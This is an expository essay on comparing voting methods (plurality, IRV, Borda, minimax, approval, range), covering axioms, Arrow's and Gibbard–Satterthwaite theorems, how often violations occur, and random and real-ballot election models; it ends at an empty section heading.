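# Comparing voting methods beyond axioms: how often axioms are violated, how representative winners are, and how much strategic voting pays

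## Voting methods, axioms and the impossibility theorems

A voting method is a rule that picks an election's winner from the ballots. With two candidates, the choice of method is easy. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, elects a candidate whom every voter prefers, and breaks a tie in favor of a candidate who gains any support. With three or more candidates, sensible methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, and it is much harder to say which is best.

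Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the debate over voting methods in the eighteenth century, each with his own proposal. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a voting method ought to meet and asked which methods meet them, instead of studying one method at a time. Voting theorists call such conditions axioms, though Arrow considered his own to be value judgments rather than indubitable truths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes. The usual way to compare voting methods is still a table of which axioms each one meets. Such a table doesn't show how often a method violates an axiom, how well its winners represent the electorate, or how much voters gain by misreporting their preferences, all of which researchers can measure.

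### Ballots and methods

A ballot is a voter's report about the candidates, usually a ranking. ABC means A first, B second and C last. An election's profile is the list of all its voters' rankings. A voter votes sincerely if she reports her true order of preference, and strategically if she picks the ballot she expects to bring the best result. Real voters often submit truncated ballots, which leave some candidates unranked. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, treats the unranked candidates as tied at the bottom.

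Plurality elects the candidate ranked first on the most ballots. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), also known as ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote or the Hare rule, also starts by counting first places. If no candidate has more than half of them, IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its highest-ranked remaining candidate. This repeats until someone has a majority.

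With n candidates, the Borda count gives a candidate n − 1 points for each first-place ranking, n − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place. The candidate with the highest total wins. A candidate's total also equals the number of votes they would receive across separate two-way contests against each of the others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*). Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each rank, never more for a lower rank than for a higher one, and add up the points.

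Condorcet also started from two-way contests, but he counted wins. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons, and a Condorcet method is any method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet methods differ only in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner.

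Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Suppose A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 6 and C beats A by 2. Each candidate has one defeat, and minimax elects A because A's is the narrowest. Many Condorcet methods agree with minimax when there are three candidates, as Holliday points out, but diverge when there are four or more. Condorcet-IRV, which some papers call Condorcet-Hare, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the IRV winner. Unlike minimax, it can choose differently in two profiles with identical head-to-head margins, because IRV depends on first-place rankings.

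Two other methods use a different ballot. In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In range voting, also called score voting, each voter grades every candidate on a fixed numerical scale, and the candidate with the highest average grade wins.

### A 100-voter example

Consider 100 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | Ranking |
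|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 35 | C, B, A |
| 13 | B, A, C |
| 12 | B, C, A |

A and C each have a large camp that ranks the other camp's candidate last. B has the fewest first-place votes, but nobody ranks B last.

Plurality elects A, with 40 first places against 35 for C and 25 for B. IRV also elects A. It eliminates B, whose ballots split 13 to A and 12 to C, and A wins the final count 53 to 47. The Borda count elects B with 125 points (50 from first places and 75 from second places), against 93 for A (80 and 13) and 82 for C (70 and 12). Every Condorcet method, including minimax and Condorcet-IRV, also elects B, because B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

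The rankings alone do not determine the approval winner. If every voter approves only her favourite, A wins with 40 approvals. If every voter approves her top two, B wins with 100. If the 12 voters with the ranking BCA approve both B and C while everyone else approves only her favourite, C wins with 47 approvals against 40 for A and 25 for B. All three outcomes are consistent with sincere voting, meaning that no voter approves a candidate while withholding approval from one she prefers. The rankings do not determine the range voting winner either, because the result depends on how strongly the voters feel.

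Condorcet methods, the Borda count and IRV can also each elect a different candidate. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an election with eleven voters and four candidates: one voter ranks them ACBD, one ACDB, four CABD and five BDAC. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 6–5, C 7–4 and D 6–5. B wins the Borda count with 20 points to A's 19. IRV eliminates D and then A, and C beats B 6–5 in the final round.

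### Axioms that one profile can test

A voting method satisfies an axiom only if it meets the condition in every case, so one counterexample means it fails. For some axioms, a counterexample consists of a single profile and its winner.

The Condorcet criterion requires a method to elect the Condorcet winner in every profile that has one, so that no majority prefers another candidate to the winner. Plurality and IRV violate it in the 100-voter example. The Borda count does not violate it there, but does in an 81-voter profile that Condorcet found. In that profile, A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and B has 39 first places and 31 second places, but A beats both rivals head to head. A could outscore B only if a second place earned more points than a first place. No scoring rule allows that, so no scoring rule is a Condorcet method.

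The mathematician Donald Saari does not regard this as a fault in scoring rules, and has argued from the same 81 ballots that B is the better choice. Thirty of the voters divide evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB, and three more divide evenly among ACB, CBA and BAC. The rankings in each group form a balanced cycle, and Saari takes them to cancel out. That leaves 20 voters for ABC and 28 for BAC, a majority for B. The dispute is over whether balanced cycles carry any information about who should win. A supporter of Condorcet will answer that those 33 people still have preferences between A and B, and that with them included, a majority of the electorate prefers A.

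A weaker axiom is that a method must never elect the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head. In the 100-voter example that is C, who loses to A by 47 to 53. Plurality fails this axiom. If one of 21 voters ranks ABC, seven rank ACB, seven rank BCA and six rank CBA, A wins with eight first places but loses both two-way contests by 13 to 8. IRV satisfies the axiom because its winner must beat the last remaining opponent. Borda also satisfies it, because a candidate who loses every two-way contest gets less than half the votes in each and so has a below-average Borda total.

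Minimax can, surprisingly, elect the Condorcet loser. If three candidates beat one another in a circle by wide margins, and a fourth loses to each of them by only a few votes, minimax elects the fourth because that candidate's worst defeat is the smallest. Holliday does not think this is a decisive objection to minimax, since one may reasonably care more about the size of a candidate's defeats than about their number.

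### Axioms that compare two profiles

The remaining axioms constrain how the winner may change when the ballots, the voters or the candidates change.

Monotonicity requires that a winner still win after some voters move her up in their rankings and change nothing else. IRV violates it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, six of 17 voters rank the candidates ABC, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A up to first place, B is left with four first places and is eliminated instead. C, whom those two voters rank last, then beats A by 9 to 8.

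Participation requires that voters never get a winner they prefer by staying at home. IRV violates it in the 100-voter example, a failure that voting theorists call a no-show paradox. Suppose 11 of the 35 voters with the ranking CBA do not vote. C then has 24 first places to B's 25, so IRV eliminates C instead of B. The remaining 24 CBA ballots pass to B, who beats A by 49 to 40. By abstaining, those 11 people get their second choice instead of their last. Plurality and Borda satisfy participation because a ballot never gives a lower-ranked candidate more points than a higher-ranked one. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no method can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet criterion when there are four or more candidates.

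Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) applies to methods that rank all the candidates. It requires the social order of any two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The thought behind it is that opinions about C are no evidence on whether society prefers A to B. Borda violates it in the 100-voter example. If the 40 voters with the ranking ABC switch to ACB, nobody has changed sides between A and B, yet B's total falls from 125 to 85 while A's stays at 93, and A moves above B. (C, with 122 points, now wins.)

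Many people understand IIA to mean that the winner should not change if a losing candidate withdraws. Arrow encouraged that reading by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, although in that example the voters' preferences stay fixed and only the list of candidates shrinks. There is a long-running dispute over whether he confused two conditions. Both are very demanding. In a majority cycle among three candidates, whoever wins would lose head to head to one of the other two. If the third candidate withdraws, that rival wins under any method that follows the majority between two candidates.

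Immunity to spoilers, which Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit introduced, is a weaker form of the withdrawal condition that a method can meet. If X would win without Y in the race, and X beats Y head to head, then Y's entry must not make a third candidate win. Plurality and IRV both violate this in the example. Without C, B beats A by 60 to 40, and B also beats C, but A wins when C runs. C's candidacy thus elects the candidate C's own supporters rank last. Minimax satisfies the axiom because adding a candidate Y who loses to X cannot enlarge X's worst defeat or shrink any existing candidate's, so only Y could overtake X.

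A voting method is strategy-proof if no voter, in any profile, can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Part of the appeal of this property is that it is fair to people who vote honestly or know little about how others will vote. The Borda count lacks it. If three voters have the rankings ABCD, BACD and BACD, B wins by 8 points to A's 7. But if the first voter reports ACDB instead, B drops to 6 and A, her favourite, wins. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

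The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conditions that coordinate results across profiles "interprofile" conditions. The economist Ian Little objected to such conditions as early as 1952, arguing that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and that nothing obliges the new order to resemble the old one. The objection has some force against IIA but much less against participation and strategy-proofness, because there the voter chooses between the two profiles when she decides whether to vote and how to fill in her ballot.

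Axioms about a single profile are also easier to test on data than axioms that compare two. With the complete rankings from an election, a researcher can check the Condorcet criterion by counting. Checking monotonicity or participation requires a search through hypothetical changes to the ballots, and the result depends on which changes the researcher allows.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns social welfare functions, which take a profile and return a social ranking of the alternatives rather than just a winner. He considered five conditions:

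- Unrestricted domain: the function accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: its output is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking places x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others prefer.
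- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y is the same in both.

The theorem states that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions when there are finitely many voters and more than two alternatives. Flanigan and Volić list only the last three because their definition of a social welfare function already includes the first two.

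Arrow's theorem shows that no method of ranking alternatives from voters' rankings alone can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies every condition except social ordering, which fails when the majority preferences form a cycle. The usual ranked methods avoid cycles but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Holliday observes that every ranked method in practical use does so, and thinks the plausible lesson is that the condition is too strong. That seems right for elections. Since all these methods violate IIA, it can help us choose among them only if their violations differ in frequency or seriousness.

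The theorem applies only when a wide range of profiles is possible. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons always yield a ranking. The 100-voter profile is single-peaked with B in the middle. Although 100 is even, no majority comparison is tied, so the majority ranking is B, A, C.

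Ballots with grades also fall outside Arrow's framework, since a grade carries more information than a position in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ordering candidates by their median grade, with an odd number of voters, satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Ordering them by average grade, as in range voting, does too, since a candidate's average doesn't depend on the other candidates' grades. This way around Arrow's theorem assumes that grades mean roughly the same thing to different voters. If voters may differ widely in what they call "good", their grades contain no more usable information than their rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

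### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The second theorem concerns whether voters can gain by misreporting their rankings when a method chooses a single winner. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published independent proofs in 1973 and 1975. Suppose a method selects exactly one winner for every possible profile of rankings, without using chance, and at least three candidates can each win under some profile. If the method is strategy-proof, then it is dictatorial, meaning there is one voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

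Every ranked method defined above, once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, therefore gives some voter in some profile a reason to misreport. Graded ballots avoid Arrow's theorem, but they do not avoid this problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. The general theorem covers any procedure without chance, with any kind of ballot. If three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some voter with some preferences has no ballot that is best regardless of how the others vote.

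Under range voting, one voter can sometimes change the winner by misreporting two grades by a single point each. In an example with five voters and grades from 0 to 4, A wins with an average of 2.6 to C's 2.4. If one voter whose honest grades are 2 for A and 3 for C reports 1 and 4 instead, C wins by 2.6 to 2.4.

Strategy-proof methods are possible when one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. With two candidates, majority rule is strategy-proof. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but leaves the result to chance. If the method only has to handle single-peaked preferences along a known line, electing the median voter's favourite is also strategy-proof. These exceptions are of little use in ordinary elections with three or more serious candidates, where some opportunity for strategic voting always remains. The theorem doesn't measure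 how often such opportunities arise, because a method fails strategy-proofness whether one voter could exploit it in a single contrived profile or voters could exploit it in most elections.

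## Why a list of satisfied axioms does not settle which method is better

Nurmi (2010), in *Applied Social Choice*, tabulates twelve voting methods against nine criteria, marking 1 where a method satisfies a criterion and 0 where it violates it. Such a table is useful, but it cannot alone show that one method is better than another. No method satisfies all nine criteria, and a method that violates a criterion once gets the same 0 as one that violates it constantly. The entries also do not show which criteria matter most or how bad each failure is.

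### One failure counts as much as a million

Some methods violate an axiom across large regions of the possible profiles, and others only in contrived cases. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) suggests that the usual all-or-nothing standard may hide this difference. Participation, for example, is the axiom that nobody should gain by staying at home. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) proved that with four candidates and seven voters minimax violates participation however it breaks ties. They also had a computer construct a Condorcet method that satisfies participation with four candidates and up to 11 voters, and it agrees with minimax in 99.8% of cases. A table of axioms for committees of 11 would give this method a 1 for participation and minimax a 0, although the two would almost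 always elect the same person.

Other axioms are so demanding that every reasonable method fails them. Munie, Tang and Shoham (2009) deliberately chose one of these, Maskin monotonicity, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Voting Rules*. It requires a winner to keep winning as long as no voter moves another candidate from below the winner to above. With three or more candidates, the only methods that satisfy it and respect unanimous preferences are dictatorships. A yes-or-no test therefore cannot separate the reasonable methods, but counting violations can, and minimax did better than plurality or Borda. The count needs a careful definition, because as the number of voters grew, the chance that two random profiles together formed a violation fell towards zero, while the share of profiles involved in at least one violation rose.

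### Attractive axioms conflict

Nurmi gives an example, adapted from Joaquín Pérez, in which minimax violates participation.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

B's worst defeat is by 3 votes, against D. The worst defeats of C, A and D are by 5, 7 and 9, so minimax elects B. If the four voters in the last row stay home, A's worst defeat is by 3 votes, D's by 5, B's by 7 and C's by 9. Minimax then elects A, so the four abstainers get their second choice instead of their third.

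With four or more candidates, a better rule for elections that have no Condorcet winner cannot fix this, because Moulin's theorem covers every Condorcet method. His proof needed 25 voters, but Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that 12 are enough and 11 are not. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies both axioms.

The proof for minimax alone is short and starts from a profile with six voters and four candidates. If the method elects A or B, adding a voter with the ranking ABCD makes C the only minimax winner, so the new voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. If it elects C or D, adding a voter with the ranking DCBA makes B the only minimax winner, and the new voter is again worse off for voting.

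Minimax thus gets a 1 for the Condorcet criterion and a 0 for participation, and Borda gets the reverse. Moulin's theorem does not establish how often the conflict arises. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, put the probability of the paradox with four candidates below 4% for five of the six Condorcet methods they studied, though it rises with more candidates. They also note that under minimax no single voter can gain by abstaining when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers Y. If she abstains, Y has one supporter fewer against X and still loses to X, while X at worst ties with a candidate she likes less than X.

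Even a proof that only one method satisfies a set of axioms does not settle which method is better. Holliday gives such a proof for the method that elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the smallest loss, in elections with up to four candidates and no equal margins. But other methods are each the only one to satisfy some other set of axioms, and he accepts that his theorem does not "decisively settle" which method to use. He also considers the axiom that excludes minimax the least compelling of his five.

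### Weights and severity

Two methods can sometimes be compared without deciding which criteria matter most. One method dominates another if it satisfies every criterion the other satisfies and at least one more. Nurmi reports that only three methods in his table are undominated: plurality, Borda and Kemeny's method, which finds the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences and elects the candidate at its top. Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, meets the same criteria as Kemeny's, and one of the nine criteria is met only by approval voting, so both methods should be undominated too. The test eliminates minimax because minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, however rarely it does so. Plurality can also elect one, but it remains because it satisfies participation and another axiom that minimax violates.

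Counting how many axioms each method satisfies doesn't show which is better either. In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) checks 17 methods for 14 paradoxes and finds the fewest, six each, under plurality and Borda. He warns that these totals may be "meaningless or even misleading", because some paradoxes are special cases of others, so a single fault can count twice, and some are much worse than others. The importance of a criterion can also depend on the setting. For example, consistency requires that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also win when the districts are combined. Nurmi notes that one could argue this has no practical bearing on a committee, which always counts its ballots together.

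Which method comes out best can depend entirely on which axioms are on the list. Felsenthal settles on Copeland's and Kemeny's methods. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, requires monotonicity and the Condorcet criterion and settles on minimax alone. Both use the word "monotonicity", but Darlington's version also forbids a winner from losing when new voters who rank that winner first are added. Copeland's and Kemeny's methods satisfy only Felsenthal's version.

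A 0 also doesn't show how bad the failure is. Suppose 34 voters rank the candidates ABC, 33 rank them BCA and 33 rank them CBA. Plurality elects A, who loses to each rival by 66 to 34, although B beats everyone. Now take 100 voters and four candidates, with 51 voters ranking D last and 49 ranking D first. Each group divides as evenly as possible among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB for the other three candidates. D loses to every rival by 51 to 49, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about two to one, so minimax elects D, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Both methods have elected a Condorcet loser whom a majority ranks last. B was an obviously better choice in the plurality election, but any replacement for D in the minimax election would lose to another candidate by a much larger majority.

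After proving an axiomatic result, Holliday writes that a full case for Condorcet methods "must take into account all of these approaches": which axioms a method satisfies, how likely it is to violate the others, how representative its winners are, and how much it reduces the incentive to vote strategically.

### Nurmi's ladder

Nurmi, drawing on earlier work of his own and by Eerik Lagerspetz, distinguishes five ways in which method X can be superior to method Y on a single criterion, from strongest to weakest:

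1. X never violates the criterion, while Y sometimes does.
2. Y violates it in every profile where X does, and in some others.
3. The same is true in practically all the profiles where X violates it.
4. Y has the higher probability of violating it in a plausible probability model.
5. Y violates it more often in the political cultures we are interested in.

A table of axioms records only whether a method ever violates each axiom, not in which profiles. Plurality and IRV, for example, both get a 0 for the Condorcet criterion, but with three candidates and no ties, plurality fails in every profile where IRV does and in some where IRV succeeds. IRV can fail to elect the Condorcet winner only by eliminating that candidate first, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the final count wins it. The candidate eliminated first has the fewest first places, and so loses under plurality too. If 40 voters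 rank the candidates ABC, 35 rank them BCA and 25 rank them CBA, B is the Condorcet winner and IRV elects B, but plurality elects A.

With four candidates this no longer holds. Suppose 28 voters rank the candidates ABCD, 27 BACD, 26 CABD, 12 DCAB and 7 DBAC. A beats everyone head to head and wins under plurality with 28 first places. IRV eliminates D, which lifts C to 38 and B to 34, and then eliminates A. Anyone who still thinks IRV does better than plurality on this criterion has to argue from the lower rungs. The bottom two require knowing how often different profiles occur and how voters turn their preferences into ballots.

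### The defence of axioms

A satisfied axiom holds however voters' preferences are distributed. This is an advantage because probability estimates can be sensitive to the distribution assumed. Nurmi started from a model in which every voter draws a ranking at random, then replaced 5 or 10% of the electorate with a bloc of voters who shared the same ranking. This changed the methods' Condorcet efficiency, which is how often they elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. For some numbers of candidates and voters, it also changed which method performed better.

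But the guarantee covers only the axioms that a method satisfies. Choosing between Borda and minimax requires weighing Borda's violations of the Condorcet criterion against minimax's violations of participation. Someone who declines to estimate how often these violations occur and treats the two 0s as equally serious is still making an assumption about them. That assumption has less support than a rough estimate.

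A satisfied axiom also holds in elections that nobody foresaw, and when people search for a method's weak points. Purely random elections test this poorly, so Flanigan and colleagues let an adversary choose the profile and then change each ballot slightly at random. As the electorate grows, failures of participation, monotonicity and strategy-proofness become improbable under nearly all the methods they studied, provided that the share of voters who could cause them shrinks. These failures occur only close to a tie, and a little noise usually moves the profile away from it. But failures of the Condorcet criterion and of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fill whole regions of the space of possible profiles, so an adversary can choose a profile deep inside one, where noise makes no difference.

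The adversary is therefore a strong reason to insist on the Condorcet criterion but a much weaker reason to insist on participation. According to *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (2021), the worst-case probability of violating at least one of these two criteria shrinks for many methods in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so quadrupling the voters halves it. These results are less reassuring about large blocs, such as the 11 out of 100 voters who had to stay home to exploit IRV in the previous section's example. Flanigan and colleagues also found that if noise rarely reverses a whole ranking, the number of voters needed to make violations unlikely can be enormous for some methods, such as minimax.

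Felsenthal holds that a few "cardinal sins" disqualify a method however improbable they are: electing a candidate when every voter prefers a particular rival, electing one whom a majority ranks last, failing to elect one whom a majority ranks first, and violating monotonicity. By his table, these rule out 14 of the 17 methods, including plurality, IRV, Borda and minimax. But he thinks all other paradoxes should be judged partly by how likely they are, and he chooses among the remaining methods partly by how easy they are to explain and how often they produce ties. A failure that would discredit an election deserves a heavy penalty even if it is unlikely, but an absolute veto is hard to accept because no improvement elsewhere could then compensate for a one-in-a-billion risk.

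Another argument is that axioms supply reasons to give the losers. In *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, Procaccia (2019) thinks this should be their central role, and says it works well in dividing rent. Spliddit, a website with more than 124,000 users by April 2018, shows each flatmate that, by their own valuations, no other room would have been a better deal at the prices set. Procaccia finds voting axioms much less useful for this. Monotonicity and consistency require people to reason about ballots that nobody cast. The Condorcet criterion explains a result very well, but only when there is a Condorcet winner.

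The reason that persuades the losers is usually a fact about the actual ballots, whichever axioms the method satisfies. In the 100-voter example, an official who used the Borda count could defend B's victory by pointing out that B beats both rivals head to head, even though Borda violates the Condorcet criterion in other elections. Still, axioms are more persuasive than statistics. Procaccia helped build RoboVote, a website whose methods optimize a numerical objective, and some users wanted more explanation than its estimates of voters' errors. In some cases he could point out that the winner happened to be a Condorcet winner. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022) provides some experimental support for explaining results by a method's properties. Fewer participants believed that someone else should have won with automatically generated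 explanations of this kind than with explanations written by crowd workers.

A last argument, that the statistics presuppose the axioms, does not support the all-or-nothing standard. It is true that Condorcet efficiency interests only someone who thinks Condorcet winners ought to win, and that the frequency of violations interests only someone who cares about the axiom. But one can want a method to elect Condorcet winners without holding that a single exception is as bad as a thousand. Some measures also don't depend on these axioms. Nurmi observes that someone who wants to maximize the voters' total utility might not care at all whether a method violates the Condorcet criterion. That person needs a different value judgment and has to assume that one voter's utility is comparable with another's.

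### Riker's argument against populism

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from the failures of voting methods that "the will of the people" is meaningless, and that nobody can defend democracy as government according to it. His reasons, as Nurmi summarizes them, were that every known method has at least one serious flaw, that stable outcomes are extremely rare when voters disagree along several dimensions, and that opportunities for strategic voting are everywhere. Riker preferred a liberal view, in which elections need only let voters remove rulers they do not want, and he thought plurality particularly suitable for that.

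Many critics, including Nurmi, accept the impossibility theorems but question the conclusion that election results are arbitrary. The theorems show that every method goes wrong in some profile, but not that the result is arbitrary in the profile a country actually has. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) used randomly generated profiles to examine five paradoxes and found their more extreme forms exceedingly unlikely to arise in practice. Majority cycles, the strongest support for Riker's view, also seem to be rare. Among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, Holliday knows of only two without a Condorcet winner.

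This reply has limits. In the 100-voter example, neither plurality nor IRV elects the Condorcet winner, so the choice of method can matter even when cycles are rare. Riker can also say that the ballots in those 300 elections may not have been sincere. But if possible failures were enough to discredit the popular will, they would also count against his own proposal. If A is the incumbent in the plurality example with 34, 33 and 33 voters, A stays in office even though the other 66 voters rank A last.

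## Random models, surveys and real ballots as sources of test elections

In the 100-voter example, nobody ranks B last. How often an election with 100 voters and three candidates has such a candidate depends on the model used to generate the ballots. If each voter picks one of the six rankings at random, it happens less than once in 100 quadrillion elections. If every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, it happens about once in 182. If voters and candidates are points on a line and voters prefer nearer candidates, it happens every time, because the middle candidate is never the furthest from any voter.

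All the frequencies in this field depend on where the test elections come from. Researchers generate elections from random models, build them from surveys, or use ballots from real elections.

### Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture

Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters’ Preferences*, describe such models with an urn. For three candidates under IC, the urn holds equal numbers of balls in six colours, one for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, takes the ranking its colour represents, and puts the ball back.

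Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. The urn also generates IAC if it starts with one ball of each colour and each voter puts back the ball she drew along with another of the same colour. Rankings drawn early become more likely later, so voters agree with one another more than under IC. Adding more than one extra ball each time increases this agreement further.

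With three voters and three candidates, majority cycles are more likely under IC than under IAC. IC has 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle requires one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, or one each for ACB, CBA and BAC. The three voters can hold either set of rankings in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles produce cycles, or 1 in 18. IAC has 56 equally likely ways to divide the three voters among the six rankings, and only two of them produce cycles, or 1 in 28.

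Neither model resembles real elections, and Gehrlein and Lepelley say that nobody has ever claimed otherwise. Under IC, in an electorate of a million, the margin between every pair of candidates is typically about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%. IAC allows landslides, but it has no political spectrum, so if ABC is a popular ranking, BAC is no more likely to be popular than the reverse ranking, CBA.

### The probability of a majority cycle

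As the electorate grows, the probability that a three-candidate election has no Condorcet winner approaches about 8.8% under IC and exactly 1/16, or 6.25%, under IAC.

In a large IC election with three candidates, each of the three majority comparisons is close to a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so the probability of a cycle would be 25% if the comparisons were independent. They are correlated, because a voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Across the six rankings, preferring A to B has a correlation of −1/3 with preferring B to C. As the number of voters grows, the three margins approach a normal distribution with these correlations, and the probability of a cycle approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 0.088.

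*Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) treats an election as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each of the six rankings of A, B and C. The shares add up to 1, so five of them determine the sixth, and the possible elections fill a five-dimensional region with a volume of 1/120. The part in which A beats both B and C has a volume of 1/384, which is 5/16 of the whole. B and C have the same chance as A, so under IAC, 15/16 of elections have a Condorcet winner.

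IC gives more cycles than IAC because it makes large elections near-ties. As voters are added, the share of each ranking approaches one sixth, where all three pairwise comparisons are tied, so small random deviations decide who beats whom. Under IAC, the shares stay spread out and most majorities are clear. Gehrlein and Lepelley also report that IC produces the most cycles of any model in which voters are independent and each ranking is as likely as its reverse. They therefore think IC's figure of 8.8% considerably overestimates how often cycles occur in real elections.

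### Spatial models

A spatial model places voters and candidates at points in an issue space, often drawn from a normal distribution. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest.

If the space is a line, preferences are single-peaked, so by Black's theorem an odd number of voters always produces a Condorcet winner, barring exact ties in distance. The winner is the candidate nearest to the median voter, X. If a rival stands to the right of X, the midpoint between the two is to the right of the median voter, so she and everyone to her left, a majority, prefer X. The same argument works for a rival on the left. A study that uses a one-dimensional model will therefore find no cycles with any number of candidates, but the assumption rules them out, so their absence isn't evidence about elections. Nurmi (2020) points out in *The Incidence of Some Voting Paradoxes Under Domain Restrictions*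 that the guarantee disappears with two or more dimensions.

A spatial model with one dimension is too simple for most real elections. With three candidates on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, but Plassmann and Tideman (2013) report in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* that every candidate was somebody's last choice in the vast majority of real three-candidate results they had seen. Adding dimensions solves that problem, but the researcher then has more to choose, such as how widely the candidates are scattered compared with the voters. A purely spatial model also leaves out qualities, such as competence, that appeal to voters of all opinions.

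### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. A ranking that reverses the order of d pairs of candidates has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting φ to 1 gives IC, and setting it to 0 gives every voter the central ranking. With ABC at the centre and φ = 0.5, a voter draws ABC 38% of the time, ACB and BAC 19% each, BCA and CAB 9.5% each, and CBA 5%.

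In a large electorate of this kind, A wins under plurality, IRV, Borda and every Condorcet method, so the model is a poor test of how they differ. It also cannot produce two opposed camps. The two largest groups in the 100-voter example rank the candidates ABC and CBA, but a Mallows model centred on ABC makes CBA the rarest ranking. A researcher can mix several Mallows models with different centres, but then has to choose the centres and their weights. The value of φ is also a matter of judgment. Brandt, Geist and Strobel deliberately set it to a worst case in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*.

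Kemeny's method finds the central ranking that would make the observed ballots most probable under the model. Pearce, Lipman and colleagues studied models that justify a voting method in this way and found that these models fail to capture key features of voters' preferences in political elections.

### Surveys and real ballots

Some surveys ask people to rate several politicians on a numerical scale. A researcher can turn the answers into an election by picking three of the politicians and ranking them by each respondent's ratings. These are real opinions about real people, but the politicians may never have run against each other, and it is unclear whether someone who rates one at 61 and another at 60 prefers the first. Gehrlein and Lepelley cite a study by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in which very small changes to the rating gap that counts as a preference could produce very different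 majority rankings.

Other researchers place survey respondents in an issue space based on their answers about ideology and policy, then add simulated candidates. This makes the voters, but not the candidates, more realistic than in a fully simulated spatial model.

Researchers who use real ranked ballots don't have to assume what voters think of the candidates, but there aren't many elections to study. Brandt and colleagues found 314 usable elections in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. An event that happens once in 1,000 elections would probably not appear among them. They also used 11 million elections that other researchers had derived from Netflix users' ratings, but the candidates in those elections were films. Flanigan and Volić describe a growing database of about 3,000 political elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. It includes elections under the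 single transferable vote, the version of IRV that fills several seats. People might have voted differently under another method.

The real elections available for study also come only from places and organisations that chose ranked ballots and published them, so they are not a random sample of all elections.

### Testing the models against observed elections

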